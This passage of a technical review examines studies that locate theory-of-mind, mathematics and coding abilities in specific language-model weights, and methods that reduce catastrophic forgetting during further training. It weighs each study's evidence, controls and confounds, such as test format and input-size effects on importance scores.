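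The memory explanation has support from an experiment without any theory-of-mind stories. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, replaced the extreme values in queries and keys with the average while a model was reading its prompt. These values also lie at the slow frequencies, and they appeared in every model with rotary embedding that the researchers examined and in none without it, including Jamba. In Llama-3-8B, the accuracy changed as follows:

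| Task | Intact | Extreme values replaced | Other values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Finding a 6-digit password in a text | 100% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the extreme values help the model use information from the prompt more than they help it recall facts learned in training. Another test, which also supports this, told models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom and then asked whether it was still in the United States. Intact models were right about half the time, and damaged models did better, apparently because they relied less on the false statement.

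The division is less clear than that conclusion implies. Guessing would get about half of the film reviews right, so a score of 11% means the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its score on art knowledge also fell by almost 30 points. But the experiment shows that damage at the slow frequencies can ruin performance on many tasks that depend on the prompt, and answering questions about a false-belief story is such a task. It also offers a simple explanation for the Jamba result, because that model has no concentration of extreme values to overwrite.

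### Two readings of the result

Wu and colleagues believe they have found weights that encode theory of mind. In the later talk, Wu says the ability is encoded in extremely sparse patterns of weights and is fragile because it depends on positional encoding. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, described it more loosely in a Stevens Institute of Technology news release about the journal version of the study, which appeared in August 2025. He said models reason about what people think using the same machinery that tracks where words are and how they relate to one another.

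The other reading is that the overwriting damaged a general mechanism for using the text in the prompt, which theory of mind and many other abilities depend on. This fits the results better because it explains why scores fell as much on true-belief stories as on false-belief ones, why copying and exam scores fell, and why the selected weights lie at frequencies that also stand out on plain text. Perplexity is not strong evidence against this reading. A model can predict much of an encyclopedia article from the last few words, so its perplexity may not rise much even if it uses the wider context less well.

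A weaker version of the first reading is still possible. Theory of mind may not be separate from other abilities. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports suggestive evidence that language models use theory of mind together with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means. If so, weights that serve both could be important for theory of mind without being specific to it.

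A better control would use stories that require the model to look something up but involve nobody's beliefs, such as a text about which box contains which object. If altering the weights that score highest on those stories damaged theory of mind equally, there would be little reason to call the original set theory-of-mind weights. The random weights that Wu and colleagues used can't show whether this is the case, because they are scattered across the matrix and rarely fall on the slow frequencies.

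The two readings also have different consequences for compression. Wu warns that quantisation or pruning could accidentally wipe out a model's "social circuits". If the damage is general, it should also show up in ordinary tests. Jin and colleagues saw this in Llama-3-8B. GPTQ, which doesn't protect extreme values, lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems to about 75% of the original level but left factual recall nearly intact. AWQ and SmoothQuant, which do protect extreme values, preserved both.

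## Mathematics and code

Some weights matter for almost any text, and studies of mathematics and programming show that the effect of disabling a set of weights depends heavily on whether the set includes these general ones. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, excluded them from their set of mathematics weights. Deleting the remaining set ruined the models' mathematics but did little harm to their scores on other exams. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Coding Spot*, kept the general weights in their set of coding weights, and disabling that set damaged nearly every ability they tested.

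### Weight times input

Christ and colleagues call their method MathNeuro. It borrows its score from Wanda, a pruning method that deletes the weights with the lowest scores, but it looks at the highest ones. Over N samples of text, the score is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · (‖Xⱼ¹‖ + ‖Xⱼ²‖ + … + ‖Xⱼᴺ‖)

where ‖Xⱼᵏ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over all the tokens in sample k. The score needs no gradients, so it is cheap to compute, but like the SpQR score it ignores what later layers do with the output.

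The part in brackets is the same for every weight in column j, so columns with large inputs score high along their whole length. Suppose the weights in every column follow the same bell curve, and the cut-off selects 1% of the weights in an ordinary column. It would then select about 20% of the weights in a column with inputs twice as large, and about 80% in one with inputs ten times as large. This would happen on any text. The query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive the same input, so the same columns should score high in all three.

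Whether rows also stand out depends on which weights a method compares. *Better, Faster Network Pruning*, a news article about Wanda, explains that the method compares weights only within a row, so every row contributes the same share of the selected weights. MathNeuro selects the top share of weights across a whole layer, so rows with generally larger weights can contribute more.

### Subtracting the general weights

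Christ and colleagues computed the scores once on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and once on either MMLU or RACE, a reading comprehension exam. In each layer, they kept only the weights that scored in the top K% on GSM8K but not on the other dataset.

Both lists use the same weight sizes, so only the inputs can make them differ. Let aⱼ be the input factor of column j on mathematics and bⱼ its factor on reading, and let tₘ and tᵣ be the scores a weight needs to get onto the two lists. A weight remains after the subtraction if

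tₘ / aⱼ < |Wᵢⱼ| ≤ tᵣ / bⱼ

Suppose both cut-offs are 1. In a column with a factor of 10 on mathematics and 5 on reading, weights with sizes between 0.1 and 0.2 remain. A weight of 0.3 in the same column has a higher mathematics score than any of them, but the subtraction removes it because its reading score is 1.5. No weights remain in a column with equal factors, so the subtraction removes columns that are equally large on all text, such as those of the outlier dimensions. The remaining weights all lie in columns whose inputs are relatively larger on mathematics, and they exclude the largest weights in those columns.

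The result also depends on the cut-off. Take six weights that rank A, B, C, D, E, F for mathematics and A, C, F, B, E, D for reading:

| Length of each list | Mathematics list | Reading list | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | nothing |
| 2 | A, B | A, C | B |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, C, F | B |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A, C, F, B | D |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | A, C, F, B, E | D |
| 6 | all six | all six | nothing |

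A is the most important weight for both mathematics and reading, so it never appears in the set. B is the second most important weight for mathematics, but it leaves the set once the lists are long enough for it to count as a reading weight too.

Real models show the same effect. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, removing the MathNeuro set lowered the GSM8K score further as K rose to 5%. The score then levelled off, and it began to recover when K passed 10%. Christ and colleagues explain that the top 15% of weights are much the same for every task. Raising K can therefore make removing the set less harmful, because weights that mathematics relies on also enter the general list and are left out of the set.

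When MMLU is the general text, subtracting its top weights may remove some that are used for mathematics, because MMLU includes questions on algebra, statistics and physics. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) repeated the method without these and other strongly quantitative subjects.

### Deleting the mathematics weights

Christ and colleagues tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama 3 models. For each model, they scored the weights on 500 samples per task, set the selected weights to zero, and repeated this five times with new samples. They tried eight values of K between 0.01% and 15% and reported the value that worked best for each model.

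Deleting the MathNeuro set destroyed performance on GSM8K in all five models. Scores on RACE and MMLU also fell, but in most cases only about as much as after deleting the same number of random weights. This selectivity depends on the subtraction, because when the researchers skipped it and deleted all the top mathematics weights, the models lost their performance on RACE and MMLU as well as GSM8K.

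The sets are much larger than those for theory of mind. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the best result used K = 15%, which left 1.84% of the model's weights after subtracting the RACE list and 1.51% after subtracting the MMLU list. Even the smaller share is about 300 times that of Wu and colleagues' largest mask. Each subtraction removed over four-fifths of the top mathematics weights, because they were also top weights for the other task.

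In the later version of their study, from 2025, Shomali and colleagues report the same selective damage when the mathematics weights are identified using MATH, a different set of problems. They also found it in two of the Llama models and in Qwen3 4B, both on the English tests and on German, French and Hindi translations.

### Written solutions and multiple choice

The tests differ in format as well as subject. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution step by step, while RACE and MMLU only require it to choose an option. The 2025 version adds tests, but those with written answers are also mathematical, and the other exams are also multiple choice. So the results can't show whether the model lost its mathematical ability or its ability to write a long, coherent answer.

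A small drop in per-token accuracy can spoil a written answer but would hardly change a multiple-choice score, which depends on only one choice per question. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, it will write 100 tokens without an error about 90% of the time. At 97% per token, that falls to about 5%.

Multiple-choice scores also have less room to fall. Shomali and colleagues measured the intact 1-billion-parameter Llama at 34.0% on GSM8K, 45.8% on MMLU and 37.9% on RACE. Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU and RACE and almost nothing on GSM8K. If the model lost all its reading ability, its RACE score would therefore fall by only about 13 points.

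In the sample outputs that Christ and colleagues printed, the damaged model's solution to a GSM8K problem was incoherent, while its answers to the exam questions still made sense. The model could have lost mathematics or the general ability to write long answers. A general failure is less likely because the model could still predict ordinary prose without the MathNeuro set. Deleting the top mathematics weights without subtraction raised perplexity on Wikipedia text so much that the researchers left it off their plots, but deleting the MathNeuro set did not.

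GSM8K scores also depend on how the model formats its answers. Shomali and colleagues used a strict rule, which required the answer in a set form, and a loose one, which accepted any number the model gave. In English, the intact Qwen3 4B scored 73.5% under the strict rule and 81.5% under the loose one. Deleting about 16,000 "mathematics" weights substantially improved the strict score but hardly changed the loose one. The damaged model wrote shorter solutions, which were less likely to hit the length limit, and followed the format of the examples in the prompt more closely.

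The selective damage therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that written mathematics depends on these weights more than multiple-choice exams do. It would support a stronger claim if the models could still write a summary or a set of cooking instructions after the deletion. Another useful control would be to delete weights that were on the reading list but not the mathematics list. If that also ruined GSM8K and spared the exams, the difference would come from the tests. *Math Neurosurgery* doesn't include this comparison. Deleting random weights is a weaker control, since many of them are close to zero.

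### Scaling the weights up

Christ and colleagues also tried to improve the models' mathematics by multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 in the smaller models and by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. GSM8K scores rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, or 4% to 17% of their original values, and scores on RACE and MMLU didn't get worse. They also report improvements of 5% to 35% on MATH.

Enlarging these weights improved GSM8K scores, which is limited evidence that they contribute to mathematics. A model rarely gets better by accident, but the test had only 200 problems, so the gain amounts to 6 to 12 more correct answers. The researchers also tried several multipliers and values of K and reported the best results, which exaggerates the improvement. Enlarging random weights helped some models too, though less consistently.

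The replication was less successful with larger models. Shomali and colleagues improved the 1-billion-parameter Llama's English score by up to 9.7% of its original value, or about 3 points. In the larger models, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4% to a gain of 2.4%. Shomali and colleagues suspect their multiplier of 1.01 was too small. That seems unlikely for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, because Christ and colleagues tried multipliers up to 1.075 on the same model and found that 1.01 worked best.

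When enlarging the weights helped, the model's reasoning mostly stayed the same, but it made fewer calculation errors. This suggests that the weights affect how reliably a model does arithmetic more than how it plans a solution, though the evidence comes from a few examples.

### A stable set without a clear location

With 100 or more samples per task, two MathNeuro sets made from different samples of the same data shared roughly 95% or more of their weights. Even one sample per task produced selective damage, though MMLU scores fell more than with 500 samples.

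The overlap shows that the selection is reliable, but the formula makes this likely for any two kinds of text, because the sizes of the weights don't change between samples and the average sizes of the inputs stabilize quickly. For example, a set made by subtracting news articles from recipes should also be stable.

The selected weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers, and Christ and colleagues conclude from this that mathematical reasoning is probably distributed throughout the model. But MathNeuro takes the same percentage of weights from every layer before subtracting one list from the other, so the even spread shows only that the two lists overlap to a similar degree in every layer.

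The study doesn't report how the weights are arranged within a layer. By the formula, they should fall more often in columns whose inputs are relatively large on mathematics. In the feed-forward down matrix, these columns correspond to neurons that respond more strongly to mathematical text.

Shomali and colleagues tested whether a few critical weights were responsible for the damage. They deleted random subsets of the mathematics set, with three draws at each size. Scores fell roughly in proportion to the share deleted and varied little between draws of the same size. If one or two weights had caused most of the damage, scores would have varied widely depending on whether a draw included them. In LLaMA-2's core region, by contrast, changing a single normalisation weight made the model collapse.

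They also compared the sets for different languages by dividing the number of shared weights by the number in either set. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and well above their random baseline, except in the first and last few layers. The baseline is very low, however. For two lists of 1% each, it is

0.01 × 0.99 / (2 − 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.5%

This assumes that the sets are independent, but both are based on the same weight sizes. Some overlap would therefore be likely even if the model handled mathematics differently in each language.

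English had the largest set, followed by German and French, then Hindi. This order roughly matches how well the models solve problems in these languages. Shomali and colleagues suggest that the English mathematics circuit is more distributed and resilient. But every language starts with a list of the same length, so a larger set means only that the mathematics and general lists share fewer weights. That could reflect differences between the texts, some of which are machine translations, as well as differences in mathematical ability.

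### The Coding Spot

Kim and colleagues looked for a region that serves programming in general, which they called the Coding Spot. They trained copies of each model on code in ten languages, one at a time, and computed the first-order score of every weight. They then added up each weight's scores across the ten languages and set the highest-scoring weights in the original model to zero.

The study used CodeLlama 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, all trained to follow instructions. The smallest region was 0.0025% of a model's weights, or about 200,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows that model's scores, in per cent, after disabling three regions of different sizes. HumanEval tests programming, HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande tests the ability to work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

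| Test | Guessing | Intact | 0.0025% disabled | 0.01% disabled | 0.09% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | about 0 | 97.6 | 20.1 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | about 0 | 76.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 25 | 68.0 | 42.3 | 29.5 | 23.6 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 59.1 | 44.5 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 73.6 | 60.1 | 58.4 | 49.2 |

Disabling such a small region has a large effect, but the effect isn't specific to code. With 0.0025% of its weights disabled, the model lost 97% of its score on mathematics and 79% of its score on programming. The other two models also lost a larger share of their mathematics score than of their programming score. With 0.09% of its weights disabled, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored no better than chance on MMLU and WinoGrande and barely better on HellaSwag.

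Kim and colleagues interpret the fall in mathematics scores as a sign that the region supports logical and numerical reasoning, and they describe HellaSwag as relatively stable. The format of the tests could also explain both findings, because HumanEval and GSM8K require long written answers and the others are multiple choice. GSM8K scores are also easily damaged. They collapsed when Jin and colleagues replaced extreme query and key values, which they had chosen without using any code.

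To measure how specific a region is, Kim and colleagues divide the fall in the programming score by one plus the average fall in the general scores, both in percentage points. For the smallest region, the result is 5.44 for CodeLlama and 2.70 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They suggest that training on large amounts of code gave CodeLlama a more extensive coding region. But CodeLlama's general scores averaged only 42% before any damage, and all three models level off at about 30% when badly damaged, so CodeLlama could lose only about 12 points while the Llama model could lose 36. The measure would therefore be higher for CodeLlama even if both models had lost everything, as it is for the largest region (6.82 against 2.60).

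The scoring method probably explains much of the general damage. Kim and colleagues didn't subtract the weights that score highly on ordinary text, so their region is likely to include outlier dimensions and other weights the model uses for many tasks. They also report no results for random weights, and they don't examine whether the region lies along rows or columns. In the abstracts of both the preprint and the version published in 2026, they say that disabling the region largely preserves other abilities, but the scores in the preprint don't support this.

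The study provides some evidence that programming languages share important weights. The ten training languages didn't include Python, yet the models lost the ability to solve HumanEval's Python problems. But their ability to solve mathematics problems in English declined even more, so the Python result may be part of the general damage.

### Neurons shared by programming languages

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether programming languages can be separated in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025). They studied feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, using up to 50,000 code files in each of 11 languages and the same number of English Wikipedia articles. Silencing a neuron removes whole rows and columns of weights, which the other two studies didn't test.

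For each neuron, they measured how often its activation was above zero in each language. They divided these frequencies by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₂ and computed the entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy is zero for a neuron that is active in only one language and ln 12 ≈ 2.48 for one that is equally active in all twelve. A neuron that is equally active in just two languages has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is still low, so the method can assign the same neuron to both. The researchers kept the neurons with the lowest entropy that were also active more than about half the time in at least one language.

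In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing about 400 neurons identified for one language, under 0.1% of the total, raised perplexity most in that language and had a negligible effect on the others. Silencing more neurons usually widened this gap. The gap was smaller for Java, C#, C++ and HTML, and Kargaran and colleagues conclude that the neurons they found for Java and C# were largely shared with other languages.

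Java and C# also had the internal representations that aligned best with those of the other languages in this model. The researchers measured alignment by comparing 581 code snippets, each written in seven languages, and counting how often a snippet's closest match in another language was its translation.

The neurons were even harder to separate in CodeLlama. Silencing them changed perplexity little, and silencing more than 12,500 sometimes harmed the other languages more than the target. English was the only language clearly harmed most by silencing its own neurons. Kargaran and colleagues think the cause may be CodeLlama's training, which started from LLaMA-2 and then concentrated on code. In both models, neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three of the 32 layers, where the model selects the words and symbols it will write, but CodeLlama had fewer of them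 there.

These results make a shared coding region more plausible, but a neuron shared between programming languages isn't necessarily specific to code. The difficulty of damaging C# alone also doesn't mean that C# depends on a large part of the model, because a few neurons could be vital to both C# and Java, and subtracting one language's neurons from the other's would exclude them.

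## Keeping old abilities during new training

Training a model on new data often damages its earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting provides a practical test of importance scores. If the highest-scoring weights carry an ability, protecting them during new training should preserve it. The model keeps working throughout, so the test avoids the general collapse that makes many deletion experiments hard to interpret. But protecting these weights has to preserve the ability better than protecting a random set of the same size, a control that the freezing experiment on LLaMA-2's core region lacked.

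The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) notes that few methods for language models rely only on restricting changes to important weights. Scoring billions of weights takes a lot of computation, and the approach depends on the same weights staying important from task to task, which may not happen in such large models.

### Text ability after speech training

Wang and colleagues studied how a text model changes when it is trained to accept speech. A speech encoder and an adaptor turn a recording into vectors that the text model takes as input. They used Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B as the text models and trained the models on spoken questions with written answers.

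Like the 1B model, the 8B model collapsed without its top-scoring 3% of weights. Its perplexity on text input rose from 3.12 to about 260,000, whereas removing a random 3% raised it only to 5.47. Results on speech input were similar.

The researchers then added up the text scores in each layer before and after speech training. In the 1B model, importance peaked in the later middle layers before the training and much earlier after it. In the 8B model, importance fell in every layer, but its pattern across layers stayed roughly the same. Wang and colleagues think this shift is the main reason the models got worse at text.

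The 8B model's scores may have dropped simply because the model had learned the answers used to compute them. The first-order score is proportional to the gradient, which shrinks as a model fits its data, and Wang and colleagues computed the scores on part of the training data. The size of the shift also doesn't match the loss of text accuracy. The 1B model's distribution changed more, but its accuracy fell by only 0.7 and 2.4 points on two question-answering tests, while the 8B model's fell by 4.7 and 3.0 points.

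To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues tried lower learning rates for the layers that mattered most for text. With Iᵢ as the total score of layer i before speech training, they multiplied the usual rate by

1 − 0.4 × (Iᵢ − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

The most important layer therefore trained at 60% of the usual rate and the least important at the full rate. They also tried low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns an update ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

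The table shows the 8B model's accuracy in per cent when it received the questions as text or as speech.

| Training | Llama Questions, text | Llama Questions, speech | Web Questions, text | Web Questions, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before speech training | 84.7 | – | 58.7 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.0 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 38.7 |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 81.3 | 73.3 | 57.6 | 39.6 |
| LoRA | 81.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 42.9 |

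Layer-wise learning rates and LoRA both helped. Layer-wise rates recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance on Web Questions, and LoRA did best on speech. The pattern was the same for the 1B model, though the two methods tied on the text version of Llama Questions.

The layer-wise rule can only lower the learning rate, so the average rate is lower than in full fine-tuning. Slower training might have preserved text ability whichever layers it affected. Training every layer at the same reduced average rate, or assigning the reduced rates to layers at random, would show whether the importance scores helped, but Wang and colleagues report neither control.

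### From stripes to LoRA

Wang and colleagues also use rank clustering to explain why LoRA works. They take the rows and columns as evidence that the model's knowledge of text has a low-rank structure, and argue that LoRA preserves this knowledge because its updates are also low-rank.

Stripes in gradient-based scores don't show that a matrix has low rank, because these scores can form stripes in a matrix of any rank. Even if the matrix does have low rank, a low-rank update can still change the directions that matter, because low rank only limits how many directions the update can change. For example, if W = uvᵀ for two vectors u and v, then W has rank one. The update ΔW = −uvᵀ also has rank one, and it erases W completely.

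As further evidence, Wang and colleagues show that LoRA's weight changes form clearer rows and columns than those made with layer-wise rates. But the form of LoRA's update encourages this pattern whatever the model learns. At rank one, the update is an outer product, like the gradient for a single token, so it forms stripes for the same reason. At rank 16, it is the sum of 16 such products. The stripes can be fainter, but a row of B with small entries still tends to produce a row of small changes.

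Checking whether LoRA's stripes fall on the same rows and columns as the text scores would be more informative. Even a match would pose a problem for the argument, because LoRA would then be making its largest changes to the weights that matter most for text.

The results at different ranks don't support the explanation either. At rank 24, the 8B model scored 54.7% on the text version of Web Questions and 79.3% on Llama Questions, both below full fine-tuning. Rank 24 is still very low for matrices of this size, so if low rank preserved text ability, this update should have done better than full fine-tuning. LoRA's advantage on speech may have another cause, such as less overfitting. The remedy that preserved text best treats all the weights in a layer alike, so it provides no evidence about rows and columns.

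### Freezing columns by score or at random

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether protecting high-scoring columns preserves old abilities, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They took the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, an open model trained to follow instructions in English, and trained them further on Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. Before this training, they scored the weights on 500 samples of the model's original instruction data, using the same product of weight and input size as the mathematics study by Christ and colleagues. They then added up the scores in each column (using the y = Wx convention) and froze the highest-scoring half of the columns in every matrix.

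They compared this with freezing random columns and with choosing columns by weight size alone. They also tested AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives some matrices a higher rank than others. The table shows the average drop on four English tests of chat, instruction following and mathematics, as a percentage of the original score.

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 34.1 | 32.3 |
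| Half the columns frozen, chosen by weight size | 23.0 | 21.7 |
| Half the columns frozen, chosen at random | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Half the columns frozen, chosen by score | 5.9 | 4.7 |

Freezing random columns, as a control, prevented almost half of the loss. Choosing columns by score cut the remaining loss by about two-thirds, so the scores do identify columns worth protecting. With the scored columns frozen, the models also learned the new languages about as well as with full training. Models trained with AdaLoRA forgot little too, but they learned less of the new languages. The 7B model's score for translating from English hardly changed with AdaLoRA (20.1 to 19.9), but rose to 31.0 with the scored columns frozen.

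Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared freezing columns with freezing rows or individual weights while training the 7B model on Igbo. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the original model scored 67.5%. After training, it scored 67.0% with the top columns frozen, 54.8% with the top rows frozen and 45.7% with the top individual weights frozen. With random columns frozen, it scored 56.4%.

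Freezing weights individually did worse than freezing random columns. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the highest-scoring weights hold the ability, because freezing weights individually protects more of those weights than freezing whole columns does, so it should have worked best. For compression, by contrast, Dettmers and colleagues found that choosing weights individually worked better.

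Freezing a row leaves an output dimension unchanged. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain the advantage of columns by attributing this effect to them, but when a column is frozen, every output can still change through the other columns.

The sizes of the inputs offer a better explanation. Training changes output i by

Δyᵢ = Σⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ · xⱼ

so the same change to a weight has a larger effect when its input is large. Suppose a matrix has ten inputs, one of size 10 and nine of size 1, and training changes every weight by 0.01 in a random direction. The average squared change in an output is then proportional to 100 + 9 = 109. Freezing the column with the large input removes 92% of this, whereas freezing one column at random removes 10% on average. Freezing individual weights by score would leave the small weights in the large-input column free to change, and their changes would still be multiplied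 by 10.

On this account, protecting these columns works because changing them disturbs the model most, whether or not the columns store anything. The account also fits the poor result from choosing columns by weight size, which ignores the inputs. Choosing columns by the Fisher score or by a score from SparseGPT, another pruning method, worked about as well as the original choice, and both scores also depend on input size.

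Freezing the columns also helped preserve programming ability. In the 7B model, scores on the HumanEval programming test fell by an average of 10.4% with the columns frozen, compared with 49.7% after full training. English performance generally improved as the researchers froze more of the model, and several tests levelled off only when around 60% was frozen, so the protection doesn't come from just a few columns.

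### Slowing changes to important weights

*Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* tests a softer kind of protection. For each task, the method trains a separate copy of the model and traces the score of its predicted next token back through the layers. At each matrix, it divides an output's relevance Rᵢ among the weights and inputs that produced it. Leaving out bias terms, the share of one weight for one token is

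R(Wᵢⱼ) = ½ · Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ · Rᵢ / yᵢ

This score is the weight times a number for its column (xⱼ) and a number for its row (Rᵢ / yᵢ), so it can produce stripes in the same way as gradient-based scores. The method scales the scores to a maximum of 1, sets negative ones to zero, and keeps each weight's highest score from any earlier task. During new training, it multiplies the weight's gradient by one minus that score.

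The case for protecting a few weights rests partly on the top-k mass ratio, the share of the total score that comes from the k highest-scoring weights. In Llama 3.2 3B trained with LoRA, this ratio rose towards the upper layers in some LoRA matrices and stayed flat in others. If the weights follow a bell curve and nothing else varies, the largest 1% account for 3.6% of the total, and uneven inputs raise that share. A ratio well above 1% is therefore normal and doesn't show that knowledge of a task is concentrated.

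The paper also reports that two copies of the Llama model, one trained to summarise and one to complete code, had few top weights in common. When a single model learned both tasks in turn, the overlap was much higher. The researchers conclude that learning the second task alters weights that matter for the first. But the low overlap was between two separately trained copies, which could have different top weights even if they had learned the same task. Training two copies on the same task would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

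The method had the best average in all three experiments. On Concept-1K, a set of ten tasks learned in sequence, the Llama model averaged 16.35, against 13.75 for ordinary training, the best alternative. GPT-2 averaged 7.92, against 7.57 when it reviewed old examples. On seven varied tasks from TRACE, another benchmark for learning tasks in sequence, the Llama model averaged 41.99, against 36.45 for ordinary training. The paper says the method was best on nine of GPT-2's ten tasks, but its table shows that it was best on five and tied on one.

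Less forgetting can't explain the whole gain. On Concept-1K, the Llama model also improved on the tenth task, from 15.57 to 17.28, although no later training could have made it forget that task. The method may have improved training more generally. There was no control with the scores shuffled among the weights, so it is unclear how much the choice of weights matters.

The protection also depends on the optimiser. If the method halves a weight's gradient throughout a task, Adam's rescaling of the updates largely cancels the reduction, so the weight moves almost as far as it would have with the full gradient. Scaling the gradient would therefore give little protection under Adam unless the factor was close to zero.

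### Retraining a tenth of a per cent

Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, take the opposite approach. They select the 0.1% of weights that score highest on the new task and freeze all the others. One version of their method, PIECE, uses the diagonal Fisher score. The other divides the size of the average gradient by its typical size:

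S = | average of g | / √(average of g² + ξ)

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Wang, Zhang and Zheng derive this score from a Taylor expansion, but it has another useful property. Doubling an input doubles every gradient in its column, which doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction and leaves the score almost unchanged. The same is true of rows with strong backward signals. The score therefore largely removes the stripes and favours weights whose gradients point the same way on many examples. The top weights for different tasks overlapped less with this score than with the Fisher score, as one would expect if shared stripes caused some of the overlap.

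The researchers trained models on the eight TRACE tasks in three different orders and used HumanEval to test whether they could still program. Llama 3 8B scored between 0% and 0.6% after full fine-tuning, 32% to 35% with the second version of PIECE, and 27% to 30% with LoRA. It also learned the new tasks better with PIECE than with full fine-tuning in every order.

Retraining only a few weights doesn't by itself preserve old abilities. An earlier method, MIGU, also retrained 0.1% of the weights, but it chose whole rows, those feeding the largest outputs, and Llama's programming score fell to between 0% and 5%. The choice of weights therefore matters, though the comparisons don't include a random 0.1%, which could have done as well as PIECE. Updating only the normalisation factors preserved programming nearly as well as PIECE (27% to 35%), but the model learned much less. In Qwen3 14B, which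 had only one pass through each task's data, full fine-tuning preserved programming about as well as PIECE.

Wang, Zhang and Zheng also checked whether a model forgets more when two tasks share more top weights. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation was close to zero (0.01 with the Fisher score and −0.04 with the other score). That counts against the idea that forgetting comes from overwriting shared important weights. But eight tasks make only 28 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

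### Adding layers where they do least harm

In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) leave the original weights unchanged. They skip one layer at a time and measure how much the loss rises on general exam questions. They then copy the least important layers, usually four, and train only the copies on mathematics or medicine. Each copy starts with its output matrices set to zero, so at first it doesn't affect the model's answers.

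Within the copied layers, ADEPT sets a separate learning rate for each unit, such as the query matrix or the feed-forward down matrix. A unit's importance I is the average of weight times gradient over all its weights, and its learning rate is 2(1 − I) times the base rate. Because the average covers a whole matrix, it can't show whether importance is concentrated in a few rows or columns, and positive and negative values can cancel. ADEPT's importance maps therefore only compare layers and matrices. The highest values are mostly in the early layers.

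Compared with full training, ADEPT improved average scores by up to 5.76% on general exams and 5.58% on exams in the new subject. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3 1.7B's score rose from 57.6% to 70.5% with ADEPT but fell to 51.9% with full training.

About two-thirds of ADEPT's gain in general knowledge over evenly spaced layers comes from adding the layers late in the model. The original Qwen3 1.7B scored 62.57% on MMLU. After medical training, it scored 59.06% with four new layers spread evenly through the model, 61.60% with four spread over its last 16 layers, and 62.80% with the layers ADEPT chose. On one of the three medical exams, the version with evenly spaced late layers did slightly better than ADEPT.

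Zhang, Fang and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen layers or shuffled learning rates. Their test of leaving out the added layers is unreliable because all five scores for Qwen3 1.7B are identical to those of the LoRA baseline, which suggests a copying error. They also measured importance on practice questions from the same two exams they used to test general knowledge, but using ordinary educational text instead gave similar results for the Qwen models.

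### Lost and hidden abilities

All these methods count a lower score as forgetting, but the model may still have the ability. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech models, distinguishes temporary disruption from lasting loss, because earlier work found that models can recover from large drops early in training. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, some models answered English questions partly or wholly in the new language. Training with GMT, which updates the weights with the largest gradients on the new data, led to mixed-language answers 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% when the scored columns were frozen. Such a model may still be able to answer the question but no longer reliably reply in English.

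Perplexity can exaggerate the loss in a similar way. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) tested speech-recognition models on plain Japanese text. One model gave 78% of its probability to special tokens used only for speech. If it did this at every step, its perplexity would be about 4.5 times higher even if its ranking of ordinary words hadn't changed. After the researchers removed the special tokens from the calculation, perplexity was still much higher than the original model's, so part of the increase reflected a real loss of ability.

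A little retraining can help distinguish the two kinds of loss. For example, the damaged LLaMA-2 recovered its English after brief training on Chinese.

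## Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Another way to look for a skill in the weights is to train a model on it and see which weights change. Most studies of this kind use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce answers from people or other models.

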